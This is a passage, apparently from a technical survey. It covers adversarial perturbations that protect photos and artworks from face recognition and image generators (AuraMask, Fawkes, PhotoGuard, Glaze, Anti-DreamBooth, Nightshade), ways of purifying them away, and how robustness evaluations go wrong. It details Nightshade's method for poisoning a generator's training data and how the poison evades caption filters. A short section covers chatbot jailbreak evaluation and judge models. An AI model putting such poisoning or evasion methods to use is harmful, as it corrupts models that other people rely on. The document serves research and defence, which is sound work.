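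SAIA-8 doesn't measure trust. Logas and colleagues dropped every statement about whether a filter protects privacy, because answers to those statements didn't fit well with answers to the rest and because trust depends on much besides the picture. Scores can therefore show that people dislike a visible flaw, but the evidence that they distrust an invisible change comes from the 15 interviews.

### Filters that people are meant to see

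AuraMask, published in May 2026, drops the aim of making changes invisible. It produces photo filters that imitate popular Instagram effects while disrupting face recognition. Its four designers evaluated the filters with the SAIA-8 scale, which three of them had worked on: Lagogiannis (then publishing as Logas), Rosa Arriaga and Sauvik Das.

Fawkes and LowKey search for a new perturbation for every photo, which can take minutes. AuraMask instead trains a neural network, g, that can then filter any photo in one to three seconds. Apart from a constant, its training objective is

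minimise over g: the average over photos x of |S(f(x), f(g(x)))| + A(g(x), h(x))

Here f is a face recognition network, and h(x) is the photo with an ordinary Instagram-style effect. S is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A similarity of 0 is low enough to prevent a match. The absolute value stops training from pushing the similarity towards −1, which would alter the picture more for no benefit.

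A measures how different the output looks from h(x), the photo with a familiar effect applied. A cloak has to resemble the original photo, but an AuraMask filter has to resemble h(x). The filter can therefore change colours and shadows all over the image without penalty, as long as the familiar effect does the same.

Lagogiannis and colleagues made two versions of each of 40 filters. They trained the single-target version against ArcFace alone, and the ensemble version against ArcFace and a second network, VGGFace. They kept a third network, Facenet, for testing. The table shows how often each network still matched a protected photo to its original, so lower figures mean better protection. Moon is a black-and-white filter.

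| Protection | ArcFace | VGGFace | Facenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Moon, single-target | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, ensemble | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The single-target version worked almost perfectly on ArcFace and hardly at all on VGGFace. (The paper's appendix gives Moon's single-target figures as 1.5, 100 and 96.5 per cent, which does not change this pattern.) The ensemble version also worked on Facenet, a model it was not trained against.

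Matching a cloaked photo to its own original is a hard test for a cloak, because the two files are otherwise identical. An operator more often has a different photo of the person. In a test with such pairs, LowKey did far better, reducing matches to 12.2 per cent on ArcFace, 26.3 per cent on VGGFace and 2.6 per cent on Facenet. The single-target version of another filter, Sutro, had been trained against ArcFace but not the other two networks. It reduced matches to 1.5 per cent on ArcFace but left them at 78.5 per cent on VGGFace and 83.2 per cent on Facenet.

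### What 630 people thought of the filters

Lagogiannis and colleagues tested acceptance in two rounds of 315 people. They randomly assigned each participant to one of seven conditions: an unchanged photo, Fawkes, LowKey, or one of four AuraMask filters (Moon, Nashville, Dogpatch and Sutro). Participants saw the original and the protected photo side by side and filled in the SAIA-8 questionnaire. The first round used photos drawn at random from a set of 1,000, some of them blurred or dark. The second used five clear, well-lit portraits.

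Moon was the most acceptable of the six altered conditions. It scored 5.7 points above Fawkes in the first round and 8.7 points above it in the second, on a scale with a range of 32 points. It was also significantly more acceptable than LowKey in both rounds. LowKey's photos were the closest to the originals by the usual perceptual measures and Moon's were the furthest, so measured similarity predicted acceptability poorly.

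The other filters had less consistent results. In the first round, Nashville and Sutro did significantly better than both cloaks, but Dogpatch didn't. In the second, all three did significantly better than Fawkes, but none did significantly better than LowKey.

Participants also chose up to three options they would feel comfortable using on their own photos, from a grid of 12 AuraMask filters and the two cloaks. Moon, Amaro and Sutro were the favourites. But two filters, 1977 and Sierra, ranked significantly below Fawkes, so a visible style isn't enough to make a filter popular.

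Moon may have an advantage that has little to do with style, because a black-and-white photo can't show discoloured skin the way a colour photo does. Several of the earlier interviewees had complained about red or patchy skin. No group in the study saw the ordinary Moon effect without protection, so the study can't show how much the adversarial part of the filter reduced acceptance.

These results also don't show that people reject invisible changes, because participants who disliked LowKey and Fawkes were reacting to changes they could see. A perfectly invisible cloak would look like the unchanged photo in the control group, and Moon ranked first only among the altered photos. The study gives designers good reason to prefer an attractive filter to a blemished portrait, but a cloak with no visible effect might be more acceptable than either.

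Participants judged photos of strangers, and the interviews suggest that people are more sensitive about their own faces. Participants also saw the original beside the filtered photo, which friends on social media normally don't. Most importantly, they saw only single-target filters. Lagogiannis and colleagues left out the ensemble versions because these can alter the nose or add ghostly outlines around the person. So the filters people accepted were the ones that failed on other networks, and nobody has shown that people would accept the stronger ensemble filters.

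### When both photos carry the same filter

AuraMask assumes that the operator compares a filtered photo with an unfiltered one. If both photos have the same filter, most of the protection disappears. With the ensemble version of Sutro on both, ArcFace matched 97 per cent of pairs, compared with 90.5 per cent without any filter. Facenet matched 77 per cent and VGGFace 72 per cent. The filter apparently moves all of a person's photos in a similar way, so they stay close to each other. Fawkes has a similar problem when the probe and reference photos are both cloaked.

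Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that people vary their filters, since separately trained filters are unlikely to move a face to the same place. Their results only partly support this. When one photo had the ensemble version of Sutro and the other had Moon, Nashville or Dogpatch, no network matched more than 16 per cent of pairs. But in the three combinations without Sutro, ArcFace still matched 88 to 93 per cent, and a user can't tell from the look of two filters whether they will work together.

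An operator could also apply the filters to its own unfiltered reference photos, because the code and the trained networks are public. Each filter takes one to three seconds, so trying all 40 on a photo would take two minutes at most. Lagogiannis and colleagues point out that designers can keep producing new filters, and eventually a different one for every photo, but they say the security of such a scheme still needs testing.

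### What a faint budget costs

A limit on visible change puts appearance ahead of protection. Wang and colleagues call this the wrong priority. They write the usual cloaking problem as

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D is the distance between two embeddings. PerceptFace is based on the reverse problem, which looks for the altered face x̂ that solves

maximise V(x̂, x) subject to S(f(x̂), f(x)) < τ

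Here V is how similar the two faces look, and S is again cosine similarity. Suppose one photo needs a change of 3 units to avoid a match and another needs 7. With a budget of 5, the usual method protects only the first photo, and the owner may post both without knowing that the second is unprotected. The reverse method changes the second photo by 7, and the owner can see the result and decide whether to post it.

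PerceptFace doesn't guarantee this. To make it fast, its designers trained a network on a weighted sum of the two aims, so it can still miss the threshold. On photos from the VGGFace2 dataset, its protection rate was between 92.6 and 98.9 per cent on four open networks, 100 per cent on Amazon's service and 99 per cent on Face++. Fawkes, on its medium setting, protected 19 per cent of photos on Amazon's service and 2 per cent on Face++. These tests compared each photo with its own original, which makes Fawkes look worse than it would against a different picture.

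Faint noise is also easy to damage. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression weakened the protection from Fawkes and OPOM, which both add pixel noise, but not the protection from AMT-GAN, which adds visible make-up. Social networks compress most uploaded photos, so a faint cloak may lose some of its effect before any operator collects the picture.

PerceptFace has a drawback too, because it alters the shape of the face. When 30 participants chose between protected versions of strangers' faces, they chose PerceptFace 64.5 per cent of the time, Fawkes 27.2 per cent and AMT-GAN 4.5 per cent. They might be less willing to accept changes to their own faces, such as a slightly different nose.

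### People and software notice different things

Hiding a change from people prevents operators from filtering it out only if they filter by eye. An operator with billions of photos will use software, which can find patterns too faint for people to see.

Suppose neighbouring pixels on a plain wall differ by one brightness step, and a cloak moves each pixel up or down by two steps at random. The average difference between neighbours rises from 1 step to 2.5. Few people would notice this, but a program could detect it by subtracting neighbouring pixel values and averaging the differences. Real cloaks are less regular, so operators would use a trained detector instead. The detector mentioned earlier found nearly all photos cloaked with LowKey or the strongest version of Fawkes.

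To avoid detection by software, a protected photo has to be statistically similar to ordinary photos, whether or not it looks like the original. Wang and colleagues argue that a generated face is more similar to ordinary photos than one altered with irregular noise, even though the generated face differs more from the original. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the tool makes its pictures and don't report a detection rate.

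In *StyleAdv*, Le and Carlsson treat visibility and detection as separate problems. They criticise some earlier tools because defences can detect their changes, and others because a trained eye can see them. Their own tool edits photos with an image generator, partly because many people already make small edits before posting.

Photos altered with a visible filter may be harder to screen out, because an operator that discarded every black-and-white photo would lose many ordinary ones. But the operator could train a detector to distinguish AuraMask's version of the Moon filter from the ordinary one, since it can produce as many examples of both as it likes. Lagogiannis and colleagues don't test their filters against such a detector.

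### Suspicion, deniability and protest

Some users want a change that people they know won't notice. The transgender woman who liked her cloaked photos also worried that relatives would ask about them, and said it would be risky to explain why privacy was important to her. But an operator's software could still flag a photo with an invisible change, and she would then have no innocent explanation for the noise, because people don't add it to make a photo look better.

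Lagogiannis and colleagues argue that an attractive filter gives better deniability. Someone confronted about a filtered photo can say they just like the effect, which is believable because millions of people use similar filters. In the terms used earlier, the change is inconspicuous. The explanation is less believable if a detector can identify AuraMask's filters, or if an investigator finds the program on the person's computer.

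They also present the filters as a form of protest, which requires a visible change if the message is for people who see the photo. In support, they cite Ashley Gorski, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, who argues that the number of people taking evasive action can be evidence of the harm surveillance does. People who use invisible tools can be counted too, for instance through download figures.

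Protest and deniability are hard to combine in one photo, because a person can deny the protest only to viewers who take the filter for decoration, and those viewers miss the message. Someone who wants to protest openly could use an obvious pattern or an emoji, while someone who needs an excuse would do better with a filter that many other people use for fun.

### Where a change has to be invisible

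A change to a casual photo on social media only has to be acceptable to the person pictured and leave them recognisable to friends. A black-and-white filter meets both conditions for many people. One interviewee thought even an emoji over the face kept about 80 per cent of a casual portrait's purpose.

People's acceptance of changes to a picture also depends on where it appears. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), experts rated the acceptability of cosmetic changes to scientific charts on a scale from 0 to 4, giving 2.21 for social media posts but only 0.96 for research papers. They also considered it highly important to disclose the use of AI.

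In a plain portrait, such as one for a job application, the change needs to be invisible, at least to someone who doesn't have the original. Viewers expect a realistic likeness, and they may mistake a blotch or wrinkle from a cloak for part of the person's face. An obvious filter avoids that mistake but may look out of place.

Even an invisible change can be a problem in a photo that serves as evidence. A visible filter such as Moon can destroy the information that matters, because it would remove the colour of a bruise or a getaway car. A faint perturbation would keep the colour, but anyone relying on the photo would still want to know about the change. It is safer to keep an unaltered original and use the protected copy only for publication.

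Privacy tools for medical images must preserve the diagnostic details, but they can sometimes change the rest of the face completely. *Research progress and application of artificial intelligence in thyroid associated ophthalmopathy* describes a "digital mask" that removes a patient's recognisable features but reconstructs the eyes and eyelids with errors of about 1 per cent. Its developers recruited 420 patients to test whether doctors could still make a diagnosis from the masked images. The older method, cropping a photo to the area around the eyes, discards useful information and doesn't reliably prevent recognition. An invisible perturbation would be a poor substitute for the mask if software also analyses the image, because noise that a doctor can't see might still change the software's diagnosis.

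## Protective changes against image generators

An image generator can use a photo of someone to make a fake scene with that person in it, and can learn to imitate an artist from a handful of paintings. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that alter pictures to prevent this. Most of these tools use faint perturbations. Some are evasion attacks on a trained generator, and others poison the data a generator learns from.

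### How a generator edits a picture or learns a style

Most of the tools target diffusion models. To train one, a developer mixes random noise n into a picture x₀:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. When it is 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the original picture plus 0.87 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and a caption, and training adjusts its weights until it can estimate the noise accurately. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it estimates step by step, guided by the user's text. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments below, works on a compressed version of the picture produced by an encoder, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

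To edit a photo, the model encodes it, adds noise, then removes the noise while following a prompt such as "two men in a wedding". The user can mark parts of the photo to keep. Editing does not change the model's weights.

In fine-tuning, the user changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a few pictures whose captions name a person or an artist. DreamBooth, a popular method, links a made-up word to a person with captions such as "a photo of sks person", and the model can then show that person in any scene. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that someone can copy an artist's style with as few as 20 works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card.

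### Disrupting an edit

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a tool called PhotoGuard. Its simpler version attacks the encoder, E, by solving

minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − z‖₂² with every |δ| at most 16/255

Here z is the encoding of another picture, such as a plain grey one. People still see the photo, but the generator starts from something close to a grey rectangle. The generator still follows the text, so when Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding scene from a protected photo of two men watching tennis, the result contained wedding suits, along with obvious flaws.

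The stronger version pushes the final generated picture towards grey, so that the generator ignores the text as well. In the same example, the suits disappeared. This version has to trace the gradient back through the repeated denoising steps. The full calculation didn't fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so it used only a few steps.

One test compared 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of unprotected ones, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is higher the more two collections of images differ. The FID was 130.6 for the encoder version of the protection and 167.6 for the stronger version. Random noise of the same strength gave 82.57 even though it barely affected the edits, so only the increase above 82.57 is informative. A higher FID also shows only that the edits changed, not that they became unusable.

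PhotoGuard is an evasion tool, because the generator's weights are fixed and it fails on the altered picture itself. In these tests, the protector knew exactly which model the operator would use. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that even mild compression, at quality settings of 85 to 95 per cent, removed enough of the perturbation to allow stable edits.

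Salman and colleagues acknowledge that cropping or filtering a photo may undo the protection, and that the protection may not work on future models. They suggest that developers train each new image generator to treat existing perturbations as backdoor triggers, so that the perturbations in old photos continue to spoil edits. Developers would then be poisoning their own models to keep an evasion attack working. This would remove the protector's disadvantage of moving first, but only with developers who take part.

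*MIRAGE* (2026) attacks the check for forbidden content that commercial editors run on a picture before editing it. It makes the check flag a harmless photo, so the service refuses any edit. It reports success rates of more than 88 per cent on several commercial services, without needing their weights or the user's text. This is also evasion, though the error is a false alarm. It would not protect a photo from somebody who runs an open model without such a check.

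All these tools protect a particular file. *BlurGuard* (2025), which presents another such tool, points out that anyone who finds an unprotected copy can edit that copy instead.

### Disrupting fine-tuning on a style or a person

Glaze, from the Chicago group behind Fawkes, is a poisoning tool because a generator that learns from the altered artworks then fails to reproduce the artist's style in new pictures. The group found that the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly for this purpose, even with highly visible changes. A face recogniser's embedding mostly represents identity, but a generator's encoding also has to preserve objects, positions and colours, and the cloaks used up their allowed changes on these features rather than on style.

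Glaze therefore first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same content. It then solves

minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ is the encoder, x is the artwork, and Ω(x, T) is its copy in the target style T. LPIPS measures how visible the change is, and p is the maximum allowed. Because x and the copy show the same scene, their encodings differ mostly in style, so the perturbation acts mainly on style.

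Shan and colleagues showed artists four original works and four imitations at a time and asked whether the protection had succeeded. With p at 0.05, the artists judged it successful in more than 93 per cent of ratings, compared with under 5 per cent when the generator had learnt from unprotected works. Most artists in the survey saw imitation as a threat, so the raters had an interest in the outcome, but the low figure for unprotected works shows that they didn't simply approve of everything.

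Cloaking can protect an artist even when only some of their works are cloaked. With a quarter of the works cloaked, 87.2 per cent of ratings still judged the protection successful. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the generator's continuous output. A slightly weaker cloak may leave a face recogniser's answer unchanged, but any remaining shift in style still affects a generated picture, and an incoherent mixture of two styles is little use to an imitator.

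Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, do the same for people's faces. They contrast their task with earlier protection against deepfakes, which disrupted a fixed generator, whereas DreamBooth produces a new generator from the protected photos themselves. Their problem has the two-level form typical of poisoning:

maximise over δ: the generator's loss on the person's clean photos

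where the generator's weights minimise the DreamBooth loss on the altered photos

Their best method solves this approximately with a surrogate generator. In each round, it copies the surrogate, fine-tunes the copy on clean photos, and adjusts the noise to raise the copy's loss. It then trains the surrogate itself on the newly altered photos, so the surrogate comes to resemble the model an operator would get by training on protected photos.

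Le and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four photos of each of 50 people. The identity match in the table is the similarity between the embeddings of the generated faces and those of the real person, so a lower score means better protection.

| Photos used for fine-tuning | Identity match | Outputs with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| Four unprotected | 0.63 | 7% |
| Four protected | 0.33 | 63% |
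| Two protected, two unprotected | 0.53 | 29% |
| Four protected, then JPEG at quality 70 | 0.49 | 19% |
| Four protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 0.56 | 11% |

Forty people also judged sets of six generated pictures. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The number they judged to show the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

Le and colleagues say compression only slightly weakens the protection, because the generated pictures still had poor quality scores. But JPEG compression at quality 50 restored about three quarters of the lost identity match. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to prevent fake pictures of someone, since a blotchy fake can still be recognisable and harmful. A flawed picture is less useful to an imitator who wants saleable art, which may be one reason Glaze appears to tolerate unprotected works better.

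### Corrupting a concept for every user

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth assume that the operator fine-tunes on a few pictures and that many of them are protected. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the shared base model instead. Such a model learns from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, but only a small share show any one concept. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, more than 92 per cent of the concepts that Shan and colleagues counted each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions.

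To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, Nightshade starts with ordinary captioned dog photos. It uses a generator to produce typical cat pictures, then perturbs each dog photo until its encoding is close to that of a cat picture. The objective is almost the same as Glaze's, with the cat picture in place of the restyled artwork. People still see a correctly captioned dog, but a model trained on these photos learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

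With 100 such pictures among 100,000 new training pictures, SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, failed to draw the requested concept about 85 per cent of the time. It took about 750 plainly mislabelled pictures to reach the same rate. The damage also spread to related words, so poison aimed at "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, the model got worse at drawing everything.

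The figure of 100 depends on the size of the update, because clean pictures of dogs counteract the poison. In a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, Nightshade needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept. If that ratio held in a much larger dataset, a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would require about 4,800 poisoned ones. A film studio or a group of artists could supply that many, but one illustrator would struggle to.

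The change is faint so that the pictures can get past the software operators often use to discard pictures that don't match their captions. Such a filter caught 89 per cent of the plainly mislabelled pictures but only 47 per cent of Nightshade's, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean pictures in both cases.

### Where the fixed-weight line runs

Zhang and colleagues survey protective uses and divide the tools into those that limit what a trained generator can produce from a picture and those that limit what a generator can learn from it during training. These two groups correspond closely to evasion and poisoning, respectively.

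| Tool | What the operator does with the altered picture | What goes wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Edits it with a finished model | The edit of that picture | Evasion |
| MIRAGE | Submits it to a commercial editor | The service refuses the edit | Evasion |
| Glaze | Fine-tunes a model on an artist's work | New pictures in that style | Poisoning |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tunes a model on a person's photos | New pictures of that person | Poisoning |
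| Nightshade | Trains or updates a base model | Any user's pictures of the concept | Poisoning |

The same mathematics can serve different types of attack, as with adversarial examples used as poison. PhotoGuard's encoder version, Glaze and Nightshade all move a picture's encoding towards that of another picture. They differ in which other picture they choose and what the operator later does with the changed picture.

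The misuse that a tool prevents doesn't determine the type either. Someone who wants fake pictures of Alice can fine-tune a generator on her photos with DreamBooth. They can also use an identity adapter, a network that extracts a description of her face from a photo and passes it to a generator with fixed weights. A perturbation on her photos acts as poison with DreamBooth and as evasion with the adapter, and Alice can't know which method somebody will use. (If a service stores the description and uses it again for later requests, the case resembles the disputed one of cloaked reference photos.)

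Zhang and colleagues' survey lists five tools whose developers tested them against both fixed-weight models and fine-tuning. DLADiff and Targeted Ensemble Defense disrupt identity adapters as well as fine-tuning with DreamBooth. BlurGuard protects photos from editing, AdvPaint protects them from editors that fill in a marked area, and DORMANT prevents software from animating a person in a still photo. The survey classes all five as fixed-weight tools and treats their fine-tuning tests as an extension. A tool that works equally well against both would be the safer choice for someone protecting pictures, but the evidence is limited. For example, DLADiff's only test with people is a rating study with 10 volunteers, and Targeted Ensemble Defense protected pictures less well when the researchers tried to remove its changes from them.

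Textual Inversion, another way to teach a generator about a person, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and only learns a list of numbers for a new word. Le and colleagues describe the generator as fixed in this case. That description can mislead, because the system as a whole still learns the new word from the protected photos, and the word later produces bad pictures. By the definitions used here, this is poisoning. Anti-DreamBooth's noise also worked against Textual Inversion, reducing the identity match from 0.50 to 0.12.

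### What artists will accept

Visible changes matter more to artists than to people who post snapshots, which mainly have to remain recognisable to friends. A painter posts work to win commissions, and a client may judge its colours, brushwork and fine detail. The problem is presumably worse for pictures with flat areas of colour, such as many cartoons, because these areas hide noise poorly.

Artists can't easily keep their work offline to avoid AI imitation. More than 95 per cent of those in the Glaze survey posted their art online. About half of these expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI imitation, and 55 per cent of that group thought doing so would significantly harm their careers.

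The survey also showed 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked works each and asked whether they would post the cloaked work instead of the original. At the standard budget of 0.05, more than 92 per cent were willing or very willing. Reducing the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3 per cent. At 0.2, where the changes are clearly visible, 32.8 per cent were still willing. More than 80 per cent of artists said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which degrade a picture more obviously.

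Artists therefore have more to lose from a visible change, but many also benefit more from protection, and a third of them prioritise it. The survey can't show how artists compare with people posting snapshots, because nearly all its respondents worked as artists. It also measured what they said they would do if the alternative was theft of their style. Even so, willingness fell sharply between 0.05 and 0.2, while Glaze's success rating rose only from 93.3 to 96.1 per cent. This suggests that most artists prefer an invisible or nearly invisible change to a little extra protection.

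### Cleaning the picture first

An operator can try to remove a perturbation before using a picture, a step called purification. One common method adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which may remove the perturbation too. The second-mover argument against photo cloaks therefore also applies to protections against image generators.

In *Glaze*, Shan and colleagues tested the protection against compression, added noise, denoising and training on cloaked art. Artists still rated it successful more than 85 per cent of the time. But they counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, and several of these countermeasures damaged the imitations. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how Glaze would perform against a purifier that removes the cloak and leaves the picture in good condition.

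Later attacks were more successful. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024) found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to get around the protections tested, including Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth. LightShed, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, can detect pictures altered by Nightshade and remove the perturbation.

Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, wrote in 2023 that they were "under no illusion" that it would last, and presented it as temporary help while artists waited for laws and regulation. In *Nightshade*, they argue that even a perfect detector of poisoned pictures would help artists, because operators who discard those pictures are no longer training on them. This is a good argument if operators only filter out the pictures, but it fails if they can clean the pictures and train on them anyway. It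 also doesn't help Glaze's users much, because an imitator wants a particular artist's work and has a strong reason to clean it.

Two tools from 2025 are designed to withstand purification. Zhang and colleagues describe StyleGuard as style protection that takes purification into account. AntiPure models the operator's full process of purifying the pictures and then fine-tuning on them. This follows the same principle as designing a printed pattern to work from many camera angles, but here the changes are designed to work after the expected processing.

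The survey lists both tools as resistant to purification, but reports no external evaluation of either like the one it records for Glaze. The evidence for their resistance therefore comes mainly from their developers' own experiments, and an operator can choose a purifier that those experiments didn't include.

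## How evasion and poisoning are evaluated

Researchers test an evasion attack by altering the inputs to a fixed, trained model, so they can quickly try thousands of altered images on the same model. They test poisoning by altering the training data, and have to train a new model whenever they change a setting. Either test can easily be too weak, and the people running it often benefit if it is. For example, the designer of a defence wants attacks on it to fail, and the designer of a photo cloak wants the face recogniser to fail.

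### Attack success and robust accuracy

A tester first states the distance measure, the budget and what the attacker knows about the model, then runs the attack on a set of test images. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 360 of those 900. The attack success rate is 360/900, or 40 per cent. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it still labels correctly under attack, is 540/1,000, or 54 per cent. The two figures don't add up to 100 per cent because the attack success rate leaves out the 100 images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack.

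Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because an image counts in the model's favour whenever the attack fails on it, even if a better attack within the same budget would have worked. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers proposing robust models. In all but one case, the more thorough version of their attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported.

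Most papers had relied on projected gradient descent (PGD) or something weaker. PGD repeats the gradient-sign step many times:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, L is the loss, η is the step size, and P moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. A poor choice of η weakens the attack. Croce and Hein also found that the loss stopped rising after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps didn't give better results. An attack that runs for 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily strong.

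An attack can also fail because of its loss function. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and the size of its gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a raw score of 5 and two other labels scores of 2 and 1, so that p is about 0.94. Multiplying every score by 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but 1 − p falls to about 10⁻¹³, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the model is no safer than before. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, where nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. Dividing the raw scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

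They propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The value is −3/4 for the scores 5, 2 and 1, and also for 50, 20 and 10, where it is −30/40. It rises above zero once a wrong label has the highest score.

The AutoAttack test suite combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a version of the new loss. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and continue from the best image found so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes, making up to 5,000 queries for each image. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where a defence has made the gradient useless. The user has no settings to choose,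 and so can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones, whether by accident or on purpose.

Using several attacks matters because each may fool the model on different images. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, one attack fools it on 40 of them, and another fools it on a different 40. Accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack alone, but only 20 per cent if the attacker can use both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends averaging the worst result for each image across all attacks, instead of reporting the average for the strongest single attack.

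AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of 13 of the retested classifiers by more than 10 per cent. It has since become a common way to evaluate defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy.

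### Attacks that respond to the defence

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, because a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to defences designed later. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the stated constraints, such as the budget. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

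A defence might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient but include it when checking the result. The attacker can then look for changes just large enough to move a pixel to the next level.

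The best-known guidelines for such tests are in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where Nicholas Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers evaluate robustness for different reasons. Some want to know whether a system would withstand a real attacker, and others want to measure how far machine perception differs from human perception. Allowing only small pixel changes may be enough for comparing perception, but a test of security against real attackers has to allow the changes they would make.

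*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist that accompanies the guidelines. Researchers should state exactly what the attacker can do, report accuracy on unaltered images, and plot attack success against the budget. They should also try different kinds of attack and check that the adaptive ones do best. An attacker who sees the weights can always ignore them, so if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack is faulty. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so an attack is also faulty if the model still seems to do better than guessing at that budget.

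Researchers can complete a checklist without achieving its purpose. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* counts both the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method, and an attack designed for its own model as adaptive. Only the second meets the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients*.

Adaptive tests often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 recently published defences whose designers had already attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, which appeared a month later and runs without supervision, has a different use. It identifies weak defences, and any that survive it merit closer examination by a person.

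*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) is one recent attempt to meet these standards. It combines nine classifiers and attacks the whole system at once, including the part that weights them. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that their gradients are sound because accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger. This is mildly reassuring, but accuracy can also fall steadily under a mediocre attack and stay well above what it would be under the strongest one. A gradient-free attack, or an attack by independent researchers, would be better evidence.

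### When success is harder to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluation in this field is getting harder. Early work on image classifiers had a clear goal (a wrong label), a simple limit on how much the input could change (say, 8/255 per pixel) and an obvious score. Researchers still haven't solved that problem, which Rando and colleagues call a toy problem, but many have moved on to large language models, where the goal, limit and score are all less clear.

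An attack on a chatbot often counts as successful if the chatbot produces something harmful, but harm has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may do. An image attack has to preserve the picture's correct label, but a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the question was. The attacker may therefore type anything, and in some studies may even retrain the model. Automatic attacks outperformed human attackers on image classifiers, but people still find the worst cases on language models, so running a program like AutoAttack can't test a language model's defence thoroughly.

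Scoring is also unreliable. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the cases that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team repeating a test may be testing a different system.

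Some of these arguments about language models also apply to protecting pictures. No label settles whether a newly generated portrait still shows the right person. If researchers use the same face network to compute the protective noise and to score the generated faces, the results may look better than they should, as they may when a filter and its judge are similar. Commercial face recognition can also change without notice, as the Fawkes team suspected Microsoft's service had. Tests of cloaks against an open recogniser are still easier to define, because the system either identifies the right person or doesn't.

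### Protection success depends on the threshold

Researchers usually measure protection against face recognition by the protection success rate, the share of protected photos that the system fails to match to the right person. The rate depends on what counts as a match. In a ranking test, the system finds the n reference photos closest to the protected photo, and protection succeeds if none of them shows the right person. A larger n makes it harder for protection to succeed. A ranking test doesn't include the similarity threshold that many systems also apply.

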